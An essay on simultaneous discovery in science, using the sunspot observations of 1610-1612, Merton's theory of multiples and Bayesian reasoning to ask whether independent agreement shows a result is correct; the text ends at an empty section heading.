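# Simultaneous discovery as evidence that a result is correct

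## What simultaneous discovery is, and what it has been taken to show

Simultaneous discovery happens when two or more people make the same discovery at about the same time, without knowing of one another's work. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed the calculus in the seventeenth century, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection in the nineteenth. Historians, sociologists and scientists have collected such cases for about two centuries. They have drawn conclusions from them about how science advances and how much it owes to exceptional people. They have also concluded that a discovery is probably correct if several people made it separately.

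The telescopic discovery of sunspots is a good first case because the observers agreed on one part of what they had found but argued for years over another.

### The sunspots of 1610 and 1611

On the morning of 18 December 1610, the English mathematician Thomas Harriot looked at the Sun through a telescope and saw three dark spots. Frost and mist had dimmed the Sun enough for the eye to bear. He looked again in late January, saw no spots, and did not return to the matter until the following December. Arlt and Vaquero (2020) caution in *Historical sunspot records* that Harriot may have made his drawing of the three spots from memory, since it is separated by a year from the later ones in his manuscript. Harriot published none of this, and many of his papers came to light only in 1786.

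On 9 March 1611 Johannes Fabricius, from East Frisia, and his father David saw sunspots too. Johannes's pamphlet of June 1611 was the first publication on them. Christoph Scheiner, a Jesuit professor at Ingolstadt, later wrote that he had glimpsed sunspots through cloud that March. He began regular observations in October and described the spots in three letters, which a patron printed in January 1612. The historian William Ashworth, in Linda Hall Library's *Christoph Scheiner*, counts Harriot, Fabricius, Scheiner and Galileo Galilei as the four co-discoverers, and notes that Scheiner knew nothing of Harriot or Fabricius.

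Galileo's place among them is harder to establish. *What is a sunspot?* (2009) dates his first observations to late 1610, alongside Harriot's. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) argues that this date is probably a lie, because Galileo would surely have given it in his *Letters on Sunspots* of 1613, when priority was already in dispute. But Galileo had told Maffeo Barberini, the future pope, in June 1612 that he had begun about eighteen months before, which weakens the argument. Still, Scheiner's letters were already in print by then, and Galileo's oldest surviving drawing, from 12 February 1612, is also later than those letters, so the 1610 date rests on Galileo's word.

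The observers agreed closely about the spots themselves. On 27 November 1612 Scheiner drew the Sun in Ingolstadt at nine in the morning (about 8:10 Greenwich time), and Harriot drew it in London at 8:45. Arlt and Vaquero, who compared the two drawings, call the agreement remarkable. Scheiner's drawing has one extra circle, which he added to show how large Venus would look. Neither man could have copied the other in the 35 minutes between the drawings, and a flaw in Scheiner's lens would not have put specks in the same places on Harriot's drawing. The agreement mattered because Scheiner had spent much of his first letters arguing that the spots did not come from the telescope, the eye or the Earth's atmosphere.

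Scheiner followed Aristotle in holding that the heavenly bodies are perfect and unblemished, so he explained sunspots as many small bodies circling the Sun. Clusters of such bodies would account for the spots' irregular, changing outlines, and would also explain why he never saw the same spots return at the eastern edge some fifteen days after they had vanished at the western one.

Fabricius had already concluded that the spots lay on the Sun itself, and Galileo argued for much the same view without having seen Fabricius's pamphlet. Both men reasoned from the way a spot crosses the middle of the disc quickly, then slows and looks thinner towards the edge. A mark on a turning globe does the same, because near the edge the globe carries it almost straight towards or away from the viewer. Galileo answered the objection that spots failed to return by saying that they change shape too much for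 anyone to be sure of recognising them half a turn later.

In a book of 1630, Scheiner accepted that sunspots are on the Sun's surface, according to the University of Oklahoma Libraries. Others did not, and the German scientist Otto von Guericke still called the spots planets in 1680. Galileo was also partly wrong. He had placed the spots on the surface or just above it and compared them to clouds, but in 1769 Alexander Wilson worked out from the changing appearance of a spot near the Sun's edge that its dark centre lies lower than the surface around it.

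### Multiples, singletons and rediscoveries

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) used the word *multiple* for a discovery that two or more people make without knowing of each other's result. A *singleton* is a discovery with only one known discoverer or team. *Historical records in solar physics* (Chatzistergos 2026) describes how the astronomer George Ellery Hale made the first measurement of the magnetic field in a sunspot. That discovery counts as a singleton unless a second claimant turns up.

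A discovery may also look like a singleton only because rivals stopped working on it when they heard it had been made. Merton even claimed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, one of Merton's reasons was that scientists worry so much about being first that they must expect others to make the same discovery.

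A multiple is a *simultaneous discovery* if the versions appear before news of one could have reached the others. The discovery of Jupiter's four large moons is an example. Galileo first observed them between 7 and 11 January 1610, and Simon Marius, court astronomer at Ansbach in Germany, made his first written record of them on 8 January. Neuhäuser and Neuhäuser (2016), in *Sunspot numbers based on historic records in the 1610s*, accept that Marius found them independently.

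A *rediscovery* comes years later, when the earlier finding has been forgotten or never spread. Ibn Sahl, a mathematician in Baghdad, found the law of refraction, which gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from air into water or glass. Harriot found it again some six centuries later, before Willebrord Snell, after whom it is now named.

A simultaneous discovery can also be a rediscovery. Telescope users discovered sunspots simultaneously in 1610 and 1611, but Chatzistergos traces naked-eye reports of dark marks on the Sun back to at least the fourth century BCE. According to the Chandra X-ray Observatory, the observers of the early 1600s did not know of the Chinese and Korean records, or of the illustrated account in the English chronicle of John of Worcester. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) gives carbon nanotubes as a modern parallel. Most accounts credit their discovery to two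 groups in the 1990s, led by Donald Bethune at IBM and Sumio Iijima at NEC, although Russian researchers had reported nanotubes in the 1950s.

Simultaneous discovery depends on separate work, meaning that neither discoverer knew the other's result. Historians have to establish this for each person. Marius observed sunspots as early as August 1611, but a visiting medical student, Ahasverus Schmidnerus, showed them to him. Schmidnerus had come from Wittenberg, where Fabricius had once studied, and may have brought the news with him. Marius is therefore a good further witness to the spots, but he did not discover them.

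*Independent errors* are a more demanding condition. Two discoverers' errors are independent if one being wrong does not make the other more likely to be wrong in the same way. People can work separately and still fail this condition. In 807 a Benedictine monk named Adelmus recorded Mercury passing in front of the Sun, and observers in the twelfth century reported planets doing the same. The American Physical Society lists these among several sightings in which the supposed planet was really a sunspot. These people were very unlikely to have all been copying one another, but they shared the assumptions that the Sun has no marks of its own and that the planets are the bodies that might cross it. Anyone who assumed this and saw a dark dot on the Sun would probably make the same mistake. Johannes Kepler made it in 1607, and realised only years later that he had seen a sunspot.

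Harriot and Scheiner made their drawings of November 1612 with different instruments in different countries, so a bad lens or a tired eye in one place could not affect the other. Their errors about the positions of the sunspots were therefore independent. But astronomers trained in the same Aristotelian physics could still share errors about what the spots were.

### Four conclusions from one fact

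When several people discover the same result, others tend to conclude that the discovery was inevitable, that it did not depend on any one genius, that it was easy or obvious, or that the result is correct. These are separate claims, and one can be false while another is true, but writers often conflate them.

Inevitability is the claim that someone would have made the discovery at about that time in any case. Merton, who popularized the idea, limited it to "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". He pointed out that historians know who succeeded but usually do not know how many others worked on the problem and failed. Even the discovery of sunspots, which looks about as inevitable as any in science once astronomers had telescopes, depended on how active the Sun was. Spots were scarce from about 1645 to 1715, a period astronomers now call the Maunder Minimum. If the telescope had been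 invented then, the first observers might have searched for a long time and seen only a clear disc, which is what Harriot saw in January 1611.

A result can also be close to inevitable and false. For example, people who believed the Sun had no spots were almost bound to mistake sunspots for planets crossing it.

The claim that no single genius was needed follows most directly from a multiple, since if two people made the discovery, neither was indispensable to it. Harriot is an unusually clear example, because his drawings lay unread for most of two centuries and astronomers learned about sunspots without him. The chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and others rediscovered them. But it doesn't follow that ordinary ability was enough. Merton thought a scientific genius does alone what would otherwise take many lesser scientists, and he noted that people of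 undoubted genius often turn up in multiples. It also doesn't follow that the work was easy. Darwin had written an essay on natural selection in 1844 and was still working on his book when Wallace's letter arrived in 1858.

A discovery is easy if it takes little effort or insight. Sunspots were easy to see with a telescope, and the largest were easy to see without one, through mist or thin cloud. Yet few Europeans before 1610 recorded seeing them, which shows that an easy discovery need not be inevitable. The law of refraction is the reverse case. At least three people found it, so no one of them was essential, but centuries passed between the first and the second. Ease is not a sign of truth either, since it took little effort to see a dark dot on the Sun and mistake it for Mercury.

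The claim that a result is correct differs from the other three, which concern how people came to the result. A false result can also come about when the time is ready for it and several people of moderate talent reach it without much trouble. Large studies of multiples often address inevitability and genius but not truth. For example, in *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference, meaning that later authors cited the new papers in its place. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, and took this as support for Merton's view that discoveries arise from their historical context more than from individual genius. Their method identifies papers that served the same purpose for later researchers, which two mistaken papers could also do.

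Merton went further and wrote that multiples "confirm the truth of the discovery", though he added in the same sentence that people have sometimes arrived at errors independently.

### What it means for a discovery to be correct

"Correct" means different things for different kinds of discovery. A theorem is correct if it follows from the axioms, and a proof is correct if every step in it is valid. A mathematician may announce a true theorem based on a faulty proof, so when two people announce the same theorem, both of their proofs may be sound, or only one, or neither.

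An observation is correct if the thing observed was there, at the time and place the observer gave, and did not come from the instrument, the eye or the air in between. In 1868 the astronomers Norman Lockyer and Pierre Janssen independently made correct observations of the light of solar prominences, the bright clouds of gas that stand out from the Sun's edge. As Chatzistergos recounts, their work established that the lines in this light belong to the Sun and that astronomers can study them on any day, without an eclipse. Adelmus's report was only partly correct, because he did see a dark mark on the Sun in 807 but mistook it for Mercury.

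Theories are harder to judge because they explain what a thing is or why it happens, and they are often partly right and partly wrong. Galileo was right that sunspots turn with the Sun, but wrong to liken them to clouds if he meant that they float above its surface. Fabricius agreed with him that they turn with the Sun. When two people arrive at "the same" theory, their agreement can support only what both of them asserted, which may be much less than either believed.

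The test of a device is whether it works. In the early 1890s Hale invented the spectroheliograph, which photographs the Sun in a narrow band of colour by passing its light through two slits. Janssen had earlier added a second slit to his own spectroscope, using effectively the same principle, but nobody made use of it for many years. If each instrument isolates the colour it should, then each works, and the existence of the other adds little evidence of that. A device can also work when its makers have no good theory of it. Craftsmen, for example, were selling telescopes before anyone had printed the law of refraction.

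A claim that separate discoverers are probably right has to be about something specific they agree on, such as a statement, a sighting or part of a theory. Harriot in London and Scheiner in Ingolstadt correctly put sunspots in the same places, but observers centuries apart wrongly thought they had seen a planet cross the Sun. When is agreement between people who worked separately a good reason to believe what they agree on?

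## From Galton to Merton

In 1963, Merton wrote that multiple independent discoveries of a result confirm its truth. He estimated that observers had been remarking on such multiples for at least a century and a half. Earlier writers had mostly drawn other conclusions from the same cases, about fame, heredity and the growth of culture. Merton made the claim about truth in a single sentence of a 46-page paper, most of which concerns scientists' quarrels over who was first.

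### Ripe apples and a hidden source

The English scientist Francis Galton published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869 to show that exceptional ability runs in families. He needed lists of eminent men, and he opened his chapter on men of science by explaining why such men were hard to choose. He wrote that a scientist's reputation lasts longer, often longer than it should, if people connect his name with one striking discovery. He added that different people often make the same discovery independently at the same time, and mentioned photography, the electric telegraph and the planet Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846 after calculating where it must be.

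Galton wrote that discoveries usually come "when the time is ripe for them", meaning when the ideas they flow from are already developing in many people's minds. Just as a trifling event decides which ripe apple drops first, he argued, a small accident often decides which scientist is first to make and publish a discovery. *Ripeness* is a convenient name for the condition he described, in which the knowledge and tools that a discovery needs are widely available, so that many people could make it. He therefore concluded that being first is poor evidence of exceptional ability. He drew no conclusion about whether the discoveries were correct.

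Five years later, in *English Men of Science* (1874), Galton offered an explanation for the coincidences. He was arguing that science has many more able people than the public notices, since even the biographies of the greatest men reveal associates and competitors of unsuspected merit. Simultaneous discovery was part of his evidence. Because chance alone could not account for it, he concluded that the discoverers "had derived their inspiration from a common but hidden source".

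His cases now included natural selection and photography. He credited Niépce, Daguerre and Talbot with success in 1839 by different lines of research, and added that Thomas Wedgwood had made photographs as early as 1802 but could not fix them. The hidden source he described was vague and imperfect ideas, which circulate in conversation and books and grow until somebody sharper and quicker than the rest sees them clearly. Galton thought Pierre-Simon Laplace had taken up Immanuel Kant's nebular hypothesis, the idea that the solar system condensed out of a cloud, in this way.

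Galton reasoned that two people are unlikely to make the same discovery by chance, so something must connect them. He overlooked the possibility that the connection is the thing they discovered. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both predicted Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, which Neptune was causing. Their agreement came at least partly from Neptune itself, which makes it good evidence that the planet exists. Agreement is weaker evidence when two people could have picked up the same idea in conversation, because they could do so whether or not it is true.

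### Kroeber, Ogburn and Thomas on inevitability

Galton had first brought up multiples in a book about inherited ability, but the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber used them in his 1917 essay "The Superorganic" to argue that heredity explains little about the course of civilisation. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had used the word *superorganic* for what human societies build on top of biological life, roughly what anthropologists call culture. Edward Sapir, a fellow anthropologist, replied the same year in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*. He thought many colleagues would sympathise with Kroeber's "rigidly historical and anti-biological interpretation of culture".

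The sociologist William Ogburn (1922), in *Social Change*, quoted Kroeber's passage on multiples at length. Kroeber called the history of inventions "one endless chain of parallel instances" and thought the patent office's records alone would reveal an "inexorable order" in the advance of civilisation. His examples included the telephone, over which the litigation depended on the few hours between Alexander Bell's description and Elisha Gray's. Louis Cailletet and Raoul Pictet liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877, and their results were presented at the same scientific session. Kroeber even included the South Pole, which two parties reached in one summer.

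The South Pole is a weak example of simultaneous discovery. Everybody knew where it was, and Robert Scott had known for more than a year that Roald Amundsen was heading there too. Two expeditions in one summer are evidence that polar travel had become possible and that explorers were competing, but not that separate people had the same idea.

Ogburn, who taught at Columbia University, had drawn up a list of "great questions" fairly early in life, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*. One was whether great men influence the course of change independently of social forces. In *Social Change* he approached that question through inventions, which people usually credited to inborn ability. That view would suggest that a people producing more inventions had become cleverer. Ogburn agreed that inventors are unusually able. But the distribution of ability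 in a population, with a few people at each extreme and most in between, can stay the same for centuries while inventions multiply.

He thought much of the increase came from the growing stock of culture that inventors have to work with. Nobody can build a machine with wheels before wheels exist, and a modern printing press rests on thousands of earlier achievements, perhaps millions. Need alone is not enough, since people in earlier times wanted to keep their babies alive at least as urgently as people do now, and they still did not have the medicine to do it.

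This shows that an invention needs a base in existing culture, but Ogburn also wanted to know whether that base makes the invention certain. Was mathematics by the late seventeenth century advanced enough that somebody was bound to formulate the calculus? He could not answer directly, because nobody can describe the conditions for an invention fully enough to say when it is due. The aeroplane had to wait for a light, powerful engine, but that does not explain why it came when it did and not ten years earlier. People call the unexplained part chance. Multiples offered a way round this difficulty. If Newton and Leibniz both formulated the calculus, the conditions for it were probably in place, whether or not anyone can list them.

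Ogburn argued that the many inventions with only one known inventor are weak counterevidence, since nobody has any reason to make an invention again once it is widely known.

Dorothy Thomas compiled a list of multiples to show how common they are. She and Ogburn published it in 1922 in the article "Are Inventions Inevitable?", and he reprinted it in his book. The cases come from histories of the sciences, mathematics and mechanical invention, so nearly all date from the last few centuries. The compilers ignored disputes over priority, which did not matter for their purpose.

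They found it harder to decide when two people had done the same thing, because one contribution was often more complete than the other. They relied on the histories, and where these differed they followed the general practice. They kept the nebular hypothesis, although Laplace had worked it out in more scientific detail than Kant. They left out the circulation of the blood because William Harvey's contribution of 1616 and Andrea Cesalpino's of 1571 were too far apart. They marked doubtful dates and some doubtful names with a question mark, and wrote "claimed by" for some contested devices, such as the telescope and the steamboat.

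Most of the list's 148 entries name two people, but the telescope has nine claimants. This selection gives an idea of the range, with Ogburn and Thomas's dates.

| Discovery or invention | Discoverers and dates |
|---|---|
| Law of inverse squares | Newton (1666), Halley (1684) |
| Calculus | Newton (1671), Leibniz (1676) |
| Oxygen | Scheele (1774), Priestley (1774) |
| Inheritance of acquired characteristics | Erasmus Darwin (1794), Lamarck (1801) |
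| Neptune | Adams (1845), Le Verrier (1845) |
| Conservation of energy | Mayer (1843), Joule, Helmholtz, Colding and Thomson (all 1847) |
| Some results of heredity | Mendel (1865), de Vries, Correns and Tschermak (all 1900) |
| Colour photography | Cros (1869), du Hauron (1869) |
| Telephone | Bell (1876), Gray (1876) |
| Principle of hydrostatics | Archimedes (no date), Stevin (1608) |

Not all of these are simultaneous discoveries. About eighteen centuries separate Archimedes from Simon Stevin, and Gregor Mendel's work on heredity was later rediscovered. Ogburn acknowledged that most of the widely spaced cases, including Mendel's, had special explanations.

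The details are not always reliable either. The entry for sunspots dates all four discoverers to 1611, although Harriot first saw sunspots in December 1610. Another entry credits five people, including Davy, with solving the problem of respiration in 1777, but the chemist Humphry Davy was not born until 1778. The list also counts the nebular hypothesis as a multiple, whereas Galton believed that Laplace had got it from Kant. Mistakes like these matter to anyone who relies on a single entry, but they hardly affect the general point that multiples are common, since the list would still be long without dozens of its entries.

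Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 multiples includes a theory that Ogburn believed to be false. They counted the inheritance of acquired characteristics, the theory that parents pass on to their offspring changes they underwent during their lives, as an independent discovery by Erasmus Darwin and Lamarck. Yet earlier in the same book, Ogburn reminded his readers that acquired characteristics are not inherited. Including the theory was consistent with his purpose, which was to collect evidence about timing, but it means that the list cannot be treated as 148 true results.

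Ogburn was also more cautious about inevitability than his summarisers. The psychologist Floyd Allport, in a 1924 review also titled *Social Change*, attributed to him the view that culture makes inventions "possible, and in fact inevitable". Ogburn had written only that it seems probable that some inventions are inevitable. He thought somebody was very likely to combine the boat and the steam engine once both existed. But the wheel had probably been invented only once, and he could not say why rolling logs and domesticated animals had not led to it elsewhere. He supposed that a fuller account of the conditions would explain this. That may be so, but anyone can say the same of any invention that failed to appear.

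He also warned that when two peoples have the same invention, one has usually borrowed it from the other. Borrowing is much easier than inventing, and it happens even where contacts are rare and distances great. It must be easier still among scientists who read the same journals and write to each other, so a historian has to rule out borrowing before calling a discovery a multiple.

### Merton's reversal

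Merton defended the theory of multiples in his 1961 paper "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery". He believed that the theory's own history confirmed it, because people had arrived at it independently several times. Over the previous century and a half, Marxists and anti-Marxists, lawyers, engineers and biographers had all noticed multiples and drawn much the same lesson from them.

Some of the apparent rediscoveries were passed from one writer to the next. Ogburn quoted Kroeber before presenting his own list, and all three of Galton's examples from 1869 appear in both men's work. Even the genuine rediscoveries support the theory only because it is about how often people hit on the same idea. Repeated discovery does not support a theory about planets or heredity in that way.

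According to Li and colleagues, Merton's data consisted of 264 multiples from between 1600 and 1950. They call identifying such cases one by one the main obstacle to testing his theory. Later researchers compiled longer lists and counted by computer. Merton's main contribution was to change which discoveries needed explaining. Historians had treated multiples as curious coincidences and single discoveries as normal. The University of Turku quotes Merton calling singletons "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". He explained them by arguing that once a discovery is known, people who would have made it independently stop working on it.

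Ogburn had claimed only that a singleton proves nothing, because nobody repeats a known invention. Merton went further and claimed that someone else would have made the discovery if news of it had not stopped them. Brooke counts Merton's appeal to scientists' anxiety about priority among the more plausible arguments for this, and people don't usually hurry if they believe nobody else is close. But the claim that all discoveries are "in principle" multiples is open to almost no counterexample, since one can always imagine a rival who stopped on hearing the news. Historians can test it only case by case, by searching letters and notebooks for people who were working on the problem and dropped it.

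Brooke also explains that simultaneous discovery attracted some philosophers because it seems to support a simple picture of science, in which the crucial new idea becomes irresistible once enough data have accumulated. If that picture were right, agreement would be an excellent sign of truth, because the data alone would lead everyone to the same idea. Merton gave a broader account. According to the University of Turku, he attributed discoveries to an accumulated base of knowledge, to scientists sharpening one another's ideas, and to methodical procedures that make success depend less on individual cleverness. Such procedures would be a reason to expect people to agree on what is true, unless the procedures are flawed.

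Merton did not take any of this to mean that truth is a matter of social agreement. In 1937 he had criticised writers for always exempting themselves from their own claim that a thinker's place in history determines what counts as valid. He thought society could explain why scientists work on some problems at a given time without explaining whether their answers are right.

Merton also wanted to settle an old dispute about genius. The heroic theory credits all the basic advances to exceptional people, while the environmental theory says that things would have turned out much the same without them. Merton thought both were partly true, and he meant to reconcile them by treating a genius as the equal of many lesser scientists.

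Newton appears in five entries on Ogburn and Thomas's list, which between them name five other discoverers: Huygens, Halley, Leibniz, Varignon and Galileo. By Merton's reckoning, none of these discoveries needed Newton, but it took five other people to match what he did. The example shows a limit of Merton's theory, since Galileo, Huygens and Leibniz were hardly lesser scientists.

### In defence of duplicated effort

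In his 1963 paper Merton gave eight reasons for studying multiples systematically. The sixth, on pages 244 to 248, concerns money. Governments and foundations were spending far more on research than before, and administrators in both the Soviet Union and the West worried about what they called wasteful duplication. Merton found the same worry in 1828, when followers of the social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon complained that isolated scientists risked repeating experiments others had already done. In the United States, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange kept scientists informed of one another's work, partly to spare them the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that somebody else had done the same research. Merton had no objection to that, but he did object to the idea that funders should use such information to avoid supporting the same research twice.

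Merton argued that even if a discovery is bound to come anyway, that is not a reason for administrators to fund only one attempt at it. A discovery is likely to come soon only if enough competent people are working on it, and nobody knows how many are enough. A funder who cuts the number to one may therefore remove the condition that made the discovery likely. Merton conceded that duplication may be wasteful for routine problems that anyone can solve by working on them seriously, but he thought two, three or more attempts at basic problems could be well worth funding.

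Merton gave no figures, but an invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose each team independently has a one-in-five chance of solving a problem. With *n* teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 20% for one team, 67% for five and 89% for ten. With five teams there is also a 26% chance that two or more will solve it, and a funder who looks only at the outcome will call the duplication waste. An eleventh team would add about two percentage points to the chance of success. Merton wanted to find the number of teams beyond which another would not be worth its cost, though he admitted that he had barely formulated the problem, let alone solved it. Adding teams that all try the same approach would raise the chance of success by less than in this example, since they tend to fail together.

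According to Merton, writers had argued for about two hundred years that all but one of the people in a multiple were redundant, since the discovery would have happened without them. He thought they had confused having more than is strictly needed with having something one can safely do without. He preferred a newer, statistical idea of redundancy, in which efficiency raises the risk of error and some redundancy protects against it.

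The old argument also assumed that a discovery becomes part of science as soon as somebody makes it. Merton pointed out that scientists often publish a new idea or finding that nobody notices until someone else finds it again. He compared the first announcement to a signal lost in noise, which somebody must send again. For example, Mendel's work on heredity attracted little attention until three botanists reported similar results in 1900. Scientists are more likely to notice two or three announcements made at about the same time than a single one, so a second discoverer may be useful even if he adds nothing to the first one's result.

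### A claim without an argument

Merton ended his discussion of redundancy by remarking that there is "safety as well as truth in numbers of similar independent discoveries". His sentence about confirming the truth, with its caveat about independent errors, is on the next page, in a list of what multiples do for science. Just before that sentence, he wrote that multiples make scientists more likely to take up a discovery promptly.

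Merton argued at some length that multiples help a discovery to be noticed, but he gave no argument that they confirm its truth. He described no case in which scientists had good reason to believe a result because two people reached it separately. He also named none of the independently reached errors he had in mind and did not say how often they occur, so a reader cannot tell how serious an objection they are.

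The comparison with signals supplies only part of the argument. If somebody sends a message twice over a bad line, the receiver can compare the two copies and spot a garbled word, because the noise is unlikely to spoil both in the same way. But if the sender was mistaken, two perfect copies will repeat the mistake. Similarly, two discoverers protect science against one person's slip, but not against a mistake that both of them started from.

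Merton probably meant that multiples are evidence of truth, not only that scientists feel surer of a result when two people report it. The weaker reading is possible because he was listing the social functions of multiples, but his caveat about errors makes it unlikely. Two reports would make scientists feel surer of an error too, so errors are an exception only to the claim about truth.

Six pages earlier in the same paper, Merton had used multiples to make a point that fits poorly with this claim, though he did not connect the two passages. He wrote that a scientist working entirely alone is as much a fiction as the Robinson Crusoe of old-fashioned economics. Scientists who are far apart and have never met make the same discoveries because they respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". This explanation resembles Galton's common source, and forces that lead separate people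 to the same truth could also lead them to the same mistake.

Merton was mainly interested in science as a social institution with its own values, as Norman Storer describes in his *Introduction* to Merton's collected papers. In the 1963 paper Merton uses multiples chiefly to study a conflict between two of these values, originality and humility. Scientists want others to recognise that they were first, but they also feel that they ought not to care. Merton thought this discomfort explained why scholars had neglected multiples for so long. His rule of thumb was that if a biography says its subject was indifferent to priority, it will probably describe a battle over priority not many pages later. His first example was the surgeon William Halsted, whom Harvey Cushing had described as indifferent to such matters. About twenty pages later, the same book prints a letter in which Halsted claims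 to have anticipated a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by about six years.

*The Sociology of Science* (1973) reprinted Merton's papers on multiples as chapters 16 and 17, in the part titled "The Reward System of Science". They come between a study of scientists' behaviour and one of their ambivalence.

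## The argument that agreement confirms a discovery

The reasoning that Merton left out when he wrote that multiples confirm the truth of a discovery is not hard to reconstruct. If two people reach the same result separately, then either the result is correct or both of them went wrong and happened to go wrong in the same way. That would be an odd coincidence, so the result is probably correct. This inference, the *collective-confirmation argument*, needs four premises:

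1. Several people reached the same result.
2. They reached it independently.
3. People who err independently seldom make the same error.
4. Nobody picked out the case because scientists later accepted the result.

The discoverers must have found the same result, because their agreement supports only what they agree on. If one chemist reports that a substance melts at 122°C and another reports 140°C, their agreement supports only a broader claim, such as that it melts above 100°C.

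Independence here means that the researchers worked separately and that their errors have no common cause. If two chemists report 122°C but one had heard the other's figure, the second report may only repeat the first. If they worked separately but used thermometers from the same careless maker, both could be wrong by the same amount.

Even independent errors can coincide when few errors are possible. If two people answer a yes-or-no question without any contact, using different evidence, and both are wrong, they must agree, because there is only one wrong answer. The argument therefore works best when there are many possible mistakes and none is much more likely than the rest.

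The last premise concerns how we learn of simultaneous discoveries. Historians write mostly about results that later scientists accepted, so nearly all the simultaneous discoveries in their books are correct. This would be true even if agreement were useless as evidence.

### From agreement to a probability

Bayes' rule, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the probability of a claim after new evidence has come in:

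P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)]

A is the claim and E is the evidence. P(A) is the probability of the claim before the evidence, and P(E | A) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true.

Take an invented problem with eleven possible answers, of which one is right, and suppose that at the outset they all look equally likely. Each solver finds the right answer 60% of the time. The other 40% is spread evenly over the ten wrong answers, so each of them comes up 4% of the time. One solver announces answer A. The probability of that announcement is 0.6 if A is right and 0.04 if another answer is right, so the probability that A is right becomes

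(0.6 × 1/11) ÷ (0.6 × 1/11 + 0.04 × 10/11) = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%.

This is what one would expect, since the solver is right 60% of the time. Then a second solver, working independently, also announces A. The starting probability is now 60% instead of 1/11:

(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.4) = 0.36 ÷ 0.376 = 96%.

A quicker calculation gives the same figure. Both solvers are right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). They give the same wrong answer 1.6% of the time, which is 0.04 × 0.04 for each of the ten wrong answers. They therefore agree 37.6% of the time, and when they agree they are right about 96% of the time (36 / 37.6).

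A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two independent solvers who are each wrong 40% of the time will agree on it 16% of the time. They agree on the right answer 36% of the time, so the chance that an agreed answer is right drops to 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or 69%.

Now suppose there are ten wrong answers again, but one of them is a natural mistake that takes 30 of the 40 percentage points. Both solvers make that mistake 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The remaining 10 points are spread over nine other errors, and both solvers make the same one of these about 0.1% of the time. The chance that an agreed answer is right is 0.36 ÷ 0.451, or 80%.

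Finally, suppose the ten errors are again equally likely, but there is a 30% chance that the second solver follows the first one's source. When that happens, the second answer always matches the first and is right 60% of the time. The solvers agree on the right answer with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.432, and on a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.016 = 0.131. The probability that an agreed answer is right is therefore 0.432 ÷ 0.563, or 77%.

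| Situation | Agree and right | Agree and wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely errors | 36.0% | 1.6% | 96% |
| Yes-or-no question | 36.0% | 16.0% | 69% |
| One tempting error | 36.0% | 9.1% | 80% |
| Ten equally likely errors, 30% chance of a common source | 43.2% | 13.1% | 77% |

The solvers are equally accurate in every row, so the differences come only from how likely two solvers are to give the same wrong answer. Adding solvers compensates only slowly for a high chance of shared error. On the yes-or-no question, eight solvers must agree to reach the 96% that two reach when errors are spread over ten wrong answers.

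A match is also evidence that the solvers had a common source. The chance of a common source is 30% before the second solver reports and 53% (0.3 ÷ 0.563) after the answers match. It rises because a second solver who uses the first solver's source always agrees, whereas an independent one agrees only 37.6% of the time.

The calculation treated eleven answers as equally likely at the start, but many discoveries looked improbable before anyone made them. If answer A had started with a probability of one in a thousand, two independent announcements would raise it only to 18%, and a third to 77%. Two reports that would be enough to settle an ordinary question can therefore leave a very surprising claim more likely false than true.

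The figures also assume that each solver is more reliable than someone guessing, though philosophers have argued about whether this is necessary. In 1946, C. I. Lewis considered witnesses who are not very reliable but who independently tell the same story. He thought their agreement could make the story highly probable, because a false witness has so many stories to choose from, but only if each witness had at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that they needed none, and that enough agreement among known liars would make the story just as probable, provided they were independent.

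As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts, Michael Huemer and later Erik Olsson showed that Lewis was right if independence has its usual meaning in probability theory, called *conditional independence*. Two reports are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the claim is true, hearing one tells us nothing more about what the other will be. A witness without credibility is as likely to make a given claim when it is false as when it is true. By Bayes' rule, the witness's report therefore doesn't change the probability of the claim, and neither do reports from further witnesses of the same kind. Huemer later came to doubt that conditional independence captures what people ordinarily mean by independence, but the calculations here use conditional independence.

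Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* discusses a case with ten suspects for a crime, all equally likely to be guilty, and twenty witnesses who independently name Smith. If the witnesses have no individual credibility, the probability that Smith did it is still 10%, though most people feel that twenty matching accusations must be some evidence against him.

This is probably because they picture witnesses who are as likely to be honest as to lie, and such witnesses do have credibility. An honest witness always names the culprit, while a liar names one of nine innocent people. If liars choose at random, one accusation raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. A witness is worthless only if he is nine times as likely to lie as to be honest.

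The argument requires scientists to do better than they would by guessing. Those working on a problem they understand nearly always do, but careful people may do worse than guessing when the best evidence of the time points the wrong way.

Selection can make agreement look more reliable than it is, even if every solver is competent and independent. Suppose two such solvers, each right 60% of the time, answer a thousand yes-or-no questions. They will agree on about 520 and be right on about 360 of those. If historians record only the 360, every recorded agreement will be correct, and a reader may conclude that agreement is always right when it is right about 69% of the time.

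People can also select cases because they show agreement. Those who tried and failed usually go uncounted, as Merton warned. If five people each pick one of eleven answers at random, there is a 66% chance that at least two will match. Anyone who hears only about the matching pair will be impressed, although all five were guessing.

### Other arguments from agreement

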